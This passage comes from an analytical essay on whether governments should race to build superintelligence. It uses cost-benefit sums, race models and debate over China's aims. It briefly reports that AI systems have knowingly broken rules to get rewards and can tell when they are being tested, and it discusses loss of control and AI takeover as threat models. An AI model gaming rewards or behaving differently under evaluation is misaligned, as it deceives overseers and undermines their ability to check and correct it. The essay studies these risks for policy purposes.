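Even a government that acted on these sums would buy less safety than the world needs. A lower risk of extinction is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from the benefit. If Americans pay to make a catastrophe less likely, Brazilians and Chinese are safer too. An American government at w = 0 ignores the benefit to foreigners, so it stops buying safety once the next measure costs more than Americans alone gain from it.

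Suppose four measures would each cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, at costs of $100 billion, $400 billion, $1 trillion and $3 trillion. Each is worth $646 billion to Americans and an invented figure of $3 trillion to everyone else. The United States would fund only the first two if it counted only its own citizens, though all four are worth more to the world as a whole than they cost. Shulman and Thornley also use the $1 trillion case, which is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition that splits the bill.

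A modest concern for foreigners would also close some of this gap. In the example, an American government that gave foreigners a weight of 0.12 would pay for the $1 trillion measure on its own, since $646 billion plus 0.12 × $3 trillion is just over $1 trillion. The $3 trillion measure would require a weight of about 0.8.

Free-riding, or leaving others to pay for a public good that one also enjoys, makes things worse. Suppose there are two equally large countries and a measure that costs $400 billion and is worth $600 billion to each. Either country would gain $200 billion by paying for it alone, but $600 billion if the other paid. Each may therefore hold back, even though it would fund the measure if it expected no help. A strict cosmopolitan government would not be tempted to free-ride, because it would count the other country's costs as equal to its own.

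A small country has the strongest temptation to let other countries pay. The 0.1-point cut in risk is worth about $10 billion to a country of 5 million people, so it would never fund a $400 billion measure alone, and its contribution would barely affect whether others did. But it should be willing to pay a fair share if the larger countries would go ahead only on that condition.

Companies face a version of the same problem. According to Gilson, Jones says each AI lab reasons that its own restraint would change little, so it may as well carry on. Among other measures, Jones suggests taxing the chips used to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research. A government can impose such a tax on its own companies, but there is no world government to tax states.

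Free-riding is nevertheless a poor explanation for the American budget, because the United States has stopped at about $100 million, far below the point where more spending seems to stop benefiting its own citizens. Free-riding would be a better explanation if the country had stopped at $10 billion over a decade when the world would gain from $100 billion.

### Best efforts and weakest links

The harm from free-riding depends on how countries' efforts combine. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global public goods that depend on the single best effort from those that depend on the weakest link. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one country could deflect it and save everyone, so a large country would have enough reason to do it alone. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because a virus that survives in one country can spread again to all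 the others. Goods that depend on the total of everyone's efforts, such as a stable climate, fall between these two.

AI safety has parts of each kind. A reliable method of making AI systems do what people intend would be a best-effort good, since one laboratory could discover it and the rest could copy it. This helps the national-interest case, because the United States or China could pay for the discovery by itself and still gain more than it spent. But the other laboratories have to adopt the method. Some developers will leave it out if it makes systems slower or more expensive, and a government might keep it secret for fear that it would also help a rival build better AI.

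Preventing the release of a system that nobody can control is closer to a weakest-link good. Suppose ten laboratories could each cause a catastrophe this decade. Nine are careful, with a risk of 0.1 percent each, and the tenth is careless, with a risk of 10 percent. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 10.8 percent. Halving the risk at all nine careful laboratories lowers the total only to 10.4 percent, while halving it at the careless one lowers the total to 5.9 percent.

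If the careless laboratory is abroad, a nationalist government may protect its own citizens best by spending its safety budget abroad. A government that counts only its own citizens (w = 0) could rationally train foreign regulators, give away testing software or pay a poorer country to inspect its own laboratories. Foreigners would benefit incidentally. A government that spent its whole budget supervising careful companies at home might get very little for the money.

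On this view, the careless laboratory's government can also ask other countries to pay for supervision that it would have carried out anyway. This problem is familiar from negotiations over disease and pollution, and states have overcome it at least twice.

### Ozone, smallpox and carbon

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the benefits to Americans alone, which came mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. If only the United States cut its use of the chemicals, Americans would gain about $1.4 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. If other countries cut theirs too, Americans would gain about $3.6 trillion for the same cost.

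So at w = 0, the benefits to the United States would have been about 65 times the cost even if every other country had been a free-rider. The treaty made free-riding less attractive. Its members stopped trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer ones for the cost of switching. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

By coincidence, spending $10 billion on AI safety would have the same ratio of benefits to costs, 65 to 1, if it cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The evidence is weaker, though. By 1987 scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and chemical companies were developing substitutes, whereas nobody has measured how much risk $10 billion of AI safety research would remove.

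Smallpox was a weakest-link problem. The last outbreak in the United States was in 1949, but as long as the virus circulated elsewhere, the country had to keep vaccinating people and checking travellers, which cost about $150 million a year in the late 1960s. The international campaign that eradicated the disease between 1967 and 1979 cost about $300 million in total. American savings alone could have covered that cost in two years. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, even though this was during the Cold War.

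Even so, the campaign was always short of money, and in 1966 the World Health Assembly approved its budget by only two votes. Countries where people were still catching the disease paid about two thirds of the cost. One big attraction of the campaign was that every country could stop paying once the virus was gone. AI safety lacks that attraction, because supervision of AI laboratories would have to continue for as long as anyone knew how to build a dangerous system.

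Carbon emissions are a less encouraging precedent, because estimates of their damage depend heavily on whether a government counts foreigners. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two ways recent administrations had calculated it. The estimate was about $50 a tonne when it included damage worldwide, but about $7 when it included only damage within the United States, as it did under the first Trump administration.

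A rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $20 a tonne passes if the damage from each tonne is valued at $50, which counts harm to everyone, but fails at $7, which counts only harm to the country's own citizens. To adopt the rule, a government would need to give harm to foreigners at least about 0.3 times the weight it gives harm to its citizens. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration's decision to include foreigners changed the outcome on important questions, including standards for power plants and vehicle fuel efficiency.

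The cheapest AI safety measures are more like protecting the ozone layer than cutting carbon emissions. A testing centre with $100 million a year would justify its cost with such a small reduction in risk that Americans would probably gain even if no other country helped. A long slowdown is closer to cutting carbon emissions. If it cost 1 percent of GDP every year for a decade, or about $3 trillion, then on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions it would have to cut the risk by about 0.5 percentage points for the American lives saved to justify the cost. A cut of 0.2 points would be too small for a government that counted only Americans (w = 0), but easily large enough for one that counted everyone.

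## How much risk of catastrophe would each view accept to win a race?

A slowdown reduces output and may also let a rival get ahead, which is the main objection to restraint in Washington. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing AI regulations into law would lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American (CBS News). *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (Kelly and Feng, 2026) describes the argument in the White House that if America holds back, China might promise to do the same, then break its promise and overtake. But racing leaves less time for testing, which makes a catastrophe more likely. A government has to decide how much extra risk to accept for a better chance of winning.

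### The decision rule

Suppose the race can end in a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that kills everyone. Let a safe win be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. The value of losing, r, is how good a safe future is in which the rival wins, as a fraction of the value of a safe win. Then:

value of a policy = (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (chance of winning + r × chance of losing)

The chances of winning and losing are conditional on no catastrophe happening, so they add up to 1. A government should race if racing scores higher than holding back.

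A government with r = 0.2 would be indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with a 20 percent chance of victory and an 80 percent chance that everyone dies.

In a hypothetical case, two rival countries have equal populations. Each person in the winning country gets a future worth 1, and each person in the losing country gets one worth 0.2. Racing raises a country's chance of winning from 30 to 70 percent. The risk of catastrophe without racing is 5 percent.

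For a government that counts only its own people (w = 0), r = 0.2. Holding back is worth 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.418. Racing is worth 0.76 times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which equals 0.418 when the total risk is 45 percent. The government would therefore accept a race risk (the extra probability of catastrophe from racing) of up to 40 percentage points.

If the government gives the rival's people a weight of w, a win is worth 1 + 0.2w and a loss is worth 0.2 + w, so:

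r = (0.2 + w) ÷ (1 + 0.2w)

| Weight on the rival's people (w) | Value of losing (r) | Highest total risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 39.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 31.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 20.5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.0% |

A full cosmopolitan would accept no added risk of catastrophe to win the race, because either country's people would gain equally from winning. A pure nationalist would accept 40 percentage points, which in a country of 300 million means 120 million expected deaths among the government's own people. By the previous section's arithmetic, the same government should spend $10 billion to save 2,800 of them. Accepting that risk is consistent with spending that much only if the government believes that defeat would destroy four fifths of the value of its people's future.

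A value of 0.2 implies a very bleak view of defeat. Plenty of people live under governments they hate, and few of them would try to free themselves if the attempt had a four in five chance of killing everyone they know. People do risk their lives in wars, but they usually expect their families to survive. A value that low seems plausible if the rival would enslave or kill the losers, but too low if it would dictate their foreign policy and take most of the profits.

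### What would defeat be like?

A nationalist who thinks defeat would be tolerable should be cautious. If losing leaves compatriots with 0.9 instead of 0.2, a government at w = 0 accepts a total risk of catastrophe of only about 9 percent, 4 percentage points more than it faces anyway.

A cosmopolitan who thinks badly of the rival's system can accept much more risk. Suppose a victory for the rival would give its people only 0.4, because their rulers would keep most of the gains and use AI to watch them. A victory for the cosmopolitan's country still gives 1 to its people and 0.2 to the rival's. At w = 1, a win is worth 1.2 and a loss 0.6, so r = 0.5 and the highest acceptable risk is about 27 percent. This cosmopolitan would race in many cases where the nationalist who can live with defeat would not.

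Most of the world lives in neither country, which usually makes a cosmopolitan more cautious. Suppose third countries have six times the population of either rival, and their people get 0.5 whoever wins. The cosmopolitan's limit then falls from 27 percent to about 11 percent, because the result of the race makes no difference to most of the people who would die in a catastrophe. If people in those countries would get only 0.3 after the rival won, the limit rises to about 24 percent. So a cosmopolitan hawk needs to show that the rival would treat the rest of the world badly, not just its own citizens.

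Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the AI industry, has given both kinds of reason for thinking that defeat would be terrible. In June 2026 he said that the winner would get trillions of dollars of investment and millions of jobs, and that he wanted those jobs in America, according to Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026). That reason applies at w = 0. He put more emphasis on values, saying that if the world adopts Chinese AI, it will also adopt surveillance, propaganda and social control. In the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he calls losing "devastating for global values". If he is right about that, a cosmopolitan has reason to worry too.

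The two reasons need different evidence. Lost jobs and investment would do real harm, but they hardly amount to four fifths of a nation's future, so on their own they imply a fairly high r. Worldwide AI-backed tyranny would imply a low r, but it is a much more specific prediction, because China would have to be both able and willing to impose its system on countries that had lost the race.

President Trump's position is weaker evidence about r than it seems. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. He said he had none, and that his concern was being "put in a very bad position" if America doesn't win. Someone who thinks racing adds no risk should race at any r below 1, even if defeat would be only slightly worse than victory.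 To get him to slow down, an opponent would have to change his mind about the danger, not about how bad defeat would be.

Trump's policy on chips points towards a higher r, if anything. Kelly and Feng report that he reversed limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Feng calls a big tension in American AI policy. At r = 0.2, each percentage point added to China's chance of winning lowers the expected value of the race for the United States by about 0.8 percent of the value of a safe victory. A government that believed this would presumably want far more in return than a chip company's profits. But Trump may instead think the sales don't help China much.

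### American and Chinese killer robots

Cruz ranked two outcomes when he said he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones, but applying the decision rule also requires knowing how he ranks the others. Suppose first that the robots obey nobody. The four possible outcomes are then a safe American win, a safe Chinese win, a catastrophe made in America and a catastrophe made in China. Cruz prefers the American catastrophe to the Chinese one, but both are worth zero at w = 0. In Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*, Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that if either country's AI leads to catastrophe, "we're in the same boat".

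The choice between racing and holding back depends mostly on how a safe Chinese victory compares with an American-made catastrophe. Someone who would prefer the catastrophe has an r below 0, though Cruz has not said that he would.

When the interviewer pressed him, he gave an explanation that suggests he meant obedient robots. El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* reports him saying that the Chinese were going at full speed without safety limits and that America was about six months ahead. If Washington shut its industry down, he said, China would catch up in six months and take a big lead, and America would lack the tools to defend itself. He added that there had to be a balance. On this reading, he was claiming that China will build dangerous weapons whatever America does, so America can either have such weapons too or face China's without them.

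Nellis (2026) gives his reply in his title, *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*. Cruz would presumably say that this isn't an option, since the Chinese government doesn't answer to American voters. They disagree about what China would do if America held back, and neither man's view on that depends on how much he cares about foreigners. Feng points out that China wants to apply AI quickly but arguably has no interest in building a model that could destroy humanity.

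Cruz had used the same line the year before, on his own podcast. He asked Elon Musk how likely AI was to take over the world, and Musk said 10 to 20 percent within ten years. Tribune News Service reports that Cruz considered this a risk worth taking to beat China. Under the rule, accepting that risk doesn't require extreme assumptions. In the worked case, anyone who puts r below about 0.65 would accept a total risk of 20 percent, and anyone who puts it below about 0.87 would accept 10 percent. These limits assume that racing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of winning. If it raised the chance only from 30 to 40 percent, a government would have to put r below about 0.19 to accept a total risk of 20 percent.

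### Governments that want to stay ahead

The rule changes a lot if a government cares about relative gains for their own sake. In the worked case, winning puts a country 0.8 ahead and losing puts it 0.8 behind. A catastrophe leaves both countries with nothing, so the gap is zero. For a government that cares only about the gap, r is therefore −1. Holding back is worth 0.95 × (0.3 − 0.7), or −0.38, which is worse than the zero it assigns to extinction. Such a government would race at any level of risk, even if racing made extinction certain.

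Probably no government is that single-minded, but even a weaker form of the same attitude raises the risk a government will accept. A government that subtracts a fifth of the rival's welfare from its own (w = −0.2) has an r of 0 and accepts a total risk of 59 percent, compared with 45 percent for a government that is indifferent to the rival's people.

International relations scholars have long argued about whether states think this way. Realists say that they do, and that this is why cooperation between states often fails. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that a state's concern with its relative position can come from the constraints it faces, such as the possibility that a rival will use its gains to attack, without any change in what the state ultimately wants.

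The worked case should therefore include fear of attack in r and leave w at 0. Good evidence that the country could survive losing would then raise r. One possible source is the assurances that a leading country might give its rivals. Repeated dealings often reassure each side somewhat, because it can punish cheating next time. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), this reasoning fails when one side can eliminate the other. Superintelligence may make that possible if it brings a decisive advantage.

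The number of competitors also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that the pursuit of relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less once there are more than two. This suggests that cooperation on AI will be difficult, because only the United States and China are close to the front. Grieco disputes Snidal's result in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal), objecting that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them.

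### When both sides choose

The decision rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, though the rival is making the same calculation. Suppose two governments at w = 0 each have a 50 percent chance of winning if they behave alike, and the total risk rises from 5 to 15 percent if either races. If both hold back, each gets 0.57, and if both race, each gets 0.51. If only one races, it gets about 0.65 and the other gets 0.37. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Alex Capri, a trade and technology specialist quoted by CBS News, calls the American and Chinese position a prisoner's dilemma of this kind.

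*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a level of safety, s, anywhere from 0 to 1. Each team's ability to build AI is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at r. In the paper's terms, r is 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the others.

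When two teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, and µ is 1, a team that cuts its safety s by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. The gain from winning instead of losing is s × e, where e is enmity. The harm is one more point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and harm balance when s × e = ½. At full enmity (e = 1), both teams choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. At e = 0.5, they choose complete safety. For n teams, the balance is at s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

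With the payoffs of the worked case, this formula gives a risk of 37.5 percent at w = 0, where enmity is 0.8. If both governments gave the other's people a weight of 0.25, the risk would fall to 12.5 percent. At a weight of one third it would reach zero, so in this version of the model two fairly nationalist governments would take no risks.

That result is fragile because it depends on the teams' ignorance. The next table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with µ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

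| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |

Teams take more risks when they know where they stand in the race, because they can tell when neglecting safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. Better intelligence about a rival's AI programme could therefore make a race more dangerous, though it would also help to check whether the rival was keeping an agreement.

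Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With five ignorant teams instead of two, the risk is 80 percent at full enmity and 60 percent at half enmity. The risk falls as µ rises, because skill then matters more relative to recklessness. When µ = 2, two ignorant teams take no risk even at full enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. This excludes governments with r below 0, such as one that cares only about its relative position. Nobody knows µ for AI, so the percentages are not forecasts. The more believable result is that both sides take fewer risks when both mind losing less.

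### Can self-interest favour a moratorium?

In a May 2026 preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that a pause on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest even if the state cares nothing for its rival. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe.

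In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. The result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 if the two are level.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI (C) is how bad a catastrophe is, measured against the benefit of a safe win. A catastrophe is worth −C, and C can be greater than 1.
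- Uncertainty (σ) determines how reliably the more capable state wins. When σ is near 0, the smallest lead decides the race.

A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. If s is a state's own safety level and s′ its rival's:

expected payoff = chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

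If the two states are level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each wins half the time when both race or both pause. If only one races, it wins about 82 percent of the time. Against a rival that pauses, a state's payoff is 0.5 if it also pauses and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) if it races, so pausing is better once C reaches 1.59. Against a rival that races, pausing is better only once C reaches 8.86, because the state would give up most of its chance of victory while most of the danger remained.

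Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to divide the possibilities into four "strategic worlds". The table uses their formulas for two evenly matched states, and for a leader that would win 82 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| World | What happens | C if the states are level | C if one has a clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 2.60 |
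| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, the laggard races | Never | 2.60 to 3.23 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.23 |

The calculation supports their main claim. Once C is high enough, racing is no longer the best reply to a rival that pauses, and at still higher values it is no longer the best reply even to a rival that races. A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty lowers the C at which states will join a pause. At W = 0.7, evenly matched states will join at a C of 0.81. At σ = 0.2 and W = 1, they will join at 0.76 and pause alone at 2.16.

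It is easier to judge how high these thresholds are by combining W and C into a single number, r = 1 − W ÷ (1 + C), which is the value of losing on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and victory is 1. A level state joins a pause if r is at least 0.61, and pauses alone if r is at least 0.90. The worked case, with r = 0.2, corresponds to a C of only 0.25, so both nationalist governments would race. Roussel and colleagues have therefore shown that a selfish state should join a pause if it thinks defeat is much closer to victory than to extinction. A government that agrees with Cruz about China may think defeat is closer to extinction.

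The 15 percent is a judgement by Roussel and colleagues, who place it between a typical forecast of about 5 percent for extinction and an older survey's 31 percent for bad or extremely bad outcomes. Both of those figures are for AI in general, whereas the figure in the model should be the extra risk from racing. Roussel and colleagues also assume that pausing removes all the danger. If pausing still left a 5 percent risk and racing gave the same advantage in speed, level states would join a pause only at a C of about 2.7 instead of 1.59.

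Raising the 15 percent race risk makes level states more willing to join a pause but less willing to pause alone, because in the model cutting more corners brings more speed. At a race risk of 30 percent, they join a pause once C reaches 0.58 but pause alone only when C is above 21. At 5 percent, the thresholds are 2.93 and 5.16.

In the model's "moratorium", both states pause, but one of them still wins and gets superintelligence safely. This is closer to a careful race than to a ban, under which nobody would win and both countries would keep roughly what they have now. A frightened state might much prefer a ban to a careful race it has a 50 percent chance of losing. Similarly, Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula somebody always builds it, so σ measures how much the winner depends on luck.

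Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications in their model. The states choose once, although a real government could watch its rival and change course. There are only two states, and neither can choose to keep developing AI somewhat more cautiously. The race ends when one side wins, so the loser never goes on to build a dangerous system. Each state acts as a single person, with no elections or lobbyists, and the model doesn't cover how either would check that the other had paused. Roussel and colleagues accept that self-interest may be necessary for a moratorium but not enough to produce one.

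The preprint argues that governments are getting closer to the threshold, citing the growing number of warnings from scientists, polls (61 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI poses risks to humanity), President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the new safety institutes. Most of this is evidence that people think a catastrophe is more likely. The model represents likelihood with the 15 percent and uses C for how bad the catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. The American government has also moved the other way since 2023. Tribune News Service reported in 2025 that Trump had ended many of Biden's safeguards, and his remark about having no concerns over extinction came four months after the preprint.

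## Is racing in a country's own interest?

People who count only their own country's interests can still disagree about racing because they disagree about how much a winner would gain, how dangerous the race would be, and what the rival is doing.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that reportedly had influence in Washington. It rests on four premises:

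1. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to the country that leads on it.
2. China is racing to build it, or soon will be.
3. The leader can manage the risk of losing control.
4. The loser will be subordinate to the winner.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that China isn't "at all out of the game yet" and that the free world's survival is at stake. He is least confident about the third premise. He calls the control of AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He wants a big lead partly because it would give the leader some margin for error.

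The language of racing soon appeared in official documents. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative".

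The two documents make different recommendations. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) distinguishes a race to superintelligence from the older American aim of keeping a general technological lead. A government can want the best chips and the most widely used AI products without starting a crash programme to build something smarter than everyone. The commission recommended such a programme, whereas the Action Plan's slogan fits either aim.

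### Would the winner dominate?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt the first premise. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country with level 30 might easily overpower one with level 15, but perhaps not one with level 29. The winner would then need a long lead. Rivals can keep the lead short by training their own models on the leader's outputs, which is cheaper than making the original discoveries, or by stealing the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' computer security at two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop the best-funded foreign spies.

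Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, because the United States would have to prevent nuclear retaliation to impose its will on China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every warhead. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence designed them. A missile defence would have to be almost perfect, since one that stopped 99 percent of 500 warheads would still let five through.

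The best reply is that AI may soon do most AI research itself. Each generation of AI would then build the next one faster, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a lead of a few months could become enormous. Nobody can rule this out. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. But an intelligence explosion would also make the AI harder to control, and a lead would give a government no advantage if it lost control of its AI.

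A nationalist doesn't need to be certain of the first premise, because even a one in ten chance of permanent subordination would justify a lot of effort to avoid it. But the same reasoning applies to a one in ten chance of losing control of AI, so the uncertainty doesn't favour racing.

### Strong enough to win, strong enough to lose control of

Katzke and Futerman accept the first premise and use it to argue against the third. They argue that if an AI system could defeat the armies of great powers, losing control of it would endanger the country that built it. They add that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely, because it would probably come from a sudden jump in ability. If progress were gradual, rivals would keep up or intervene before any country gained such an advantage.

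The claim about severity doesn't hold for every technology. A hydrogen bomb can win a war but can't choose its own targets. Katzke and Futerman answer that superintelligence would have to act on its own to be militarily useful. That seems right for a system that plans and runs a whole campaign, but less convincing for a program that only tracks submarines. If that program failed, its owner would lose the advantage but not control of the country.

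A system could also depend on its owner. An AI that defeats China with the help of American factories, satellites and soldiers might not be able to defeat America without them. So the claim holds for a general system that acts on its own and no longer needs its makers. Aschenbrenner and the commission seem to have something close to such a system in mind, at least eventually, but a country might win with a less general or less independent one.

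An example illustrates the claim about probability. Suppose a country needs to be 15 levels ahead to dominate, and its rival is six months behind. The country would have to climb 15 levels in those six months, which would give testers about 12 days to study each system before a stronger one replaced it. With a two-year lead, they would have about seven weeks. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a long lead is safer than a short one, but it also suggests that a country with a short lead can dominate only by moving recklessly fast.

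Supporters of racing reply that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, needs advanced systems to study and to do some of the work, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much safety research consists of tests for danger, and a test is of little use if nobody can risk stopping when a system fails it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list four dangers that would remain even if alignment were solved: malicious use of obedient AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. If each of these, along with takeover by misaligned AI, had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 9.6 percent, and solving alignment completely would lower it only to 7.8 percent. They admit that the dangers may not be independent,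 since AI that obeys reliably is also easier to misuse.

Rendall and colleagues add newer evidence, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. AI systems have knowingly broken rules to get a reward, and the most advanced ones can often tell when someone is testing them. This is good evidence that companies don't reliably control the systems they have now. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which could be harder to control or could come with better control methods.

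Some advocates of racing concede that the winner would still be in danger. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, urges the free world to win but accepts that existential risks "remain for any winner". These advocates favor racing because they think losing would be worse, and Katzke and Futerman show how that can be rational. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it thought life after a safe Chinese victory would be worth more than half as much as its own safe future, it should hold back.

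### War abroad and power at home

The four premises leave out the possibility that a race ends in a war before anyone wins. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. If China can steal American research, it will keep pace and the United States won't get far ahead. If it can't, it may attack American data centres before the project is finished, because it expects to be defenceless afterwards. They see three ways out:

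- China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, in which case it isn't racing and the United States has no defensive reason to race.
- The United States hides how far it has got, which is hard to do with huge data centres.
- China thinks it may win, which means the race is close and nobody has time for safety.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race, and neither country seems likely to bomb a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary software. But in 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race could also turn a crisis there into a war.

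Two arguments against racing are in some tension, because the argument that racing risks war assumes that Beijing takes superintelligence very seriously, while the argument that China isn't racing suggests that it doesn't. They are most compatible if Beijing starts taking superintelligence seriously only late, when the United States is far ahead and China has no peaceful way to catch up.

Katzke and Futerman also question whether winning would benefit the winner's citizens. If superintelligence could overpower foreign armies, the few people who controlled it could also overpower everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup much easier. A race makes this worse because it requires speed and secrecy, which leave courts and legislatures little chance to set limits. Even if the United States won, Americans might end up subordinate to a company or a president instead of to Beijing.

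The obvious reply is that Americans have at least some influence over who controls American AI and none over who controls Chinese AI. The risk of dictatorship at home also changes the calculation less than one might expect. Suppose defeat and dictatorship at home are each worth 0.2 of a free victory. If victory brings a 50% chance of dictatorship, its expected value falls from 1 to 0.6, so the value of losing relative to winning (r) rises from 0.2 to 0.33. With a 25% chance, r rises only to 0.25. Someone firmly in favour of racing would need to think dictatorship at home very likely before this risk alone changed their mind.

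### Is China racing?

Chinese companies compete hard in AI, and the Chinese government wants the country to be strong in it. But the second premise is true only if China is trying to reach superintelligence first, or would get there if the United States held back.

The evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence is thin. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) find that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to signs that neither country was in a real race: governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between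 the leading countries, and companies released many powerful models for anyone to download.

However, Chinese companies are close behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts the gap at six to seven months. In September, Beijing also rejected American calls to slow down. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

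The size of the gap is weaker evidence of China's aims than it first seems. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States if it couldn't follow so closely. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that American companies have already tested, and pick up ideas from blog posts and conversations. Chinese companies are still racing, but they would slow down without someone to follow.

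A chip shortage could also hide China's ambitions. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, so China might look unhurried even if it badly wanted to win. A decision to pool the country's chips in one project, or to stop publishing its best models, would be better evidence that it was racing.

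Overall, the 2026 evidence fits the view that China is following quickly and wants to use AI widely. That weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it, because a supporter of racing can say that China will reach superintelligence eventually, whatever it intends now. Whether that happens depends partly on the United States. If the United States races, China has more reason to race, and the premise could become true because Americans acted on it.

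### How much trust does restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion in stages, changing the payoffs after each part of their argument. The last column of the table, calculated from their payoffs, shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before a country should too.

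| | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
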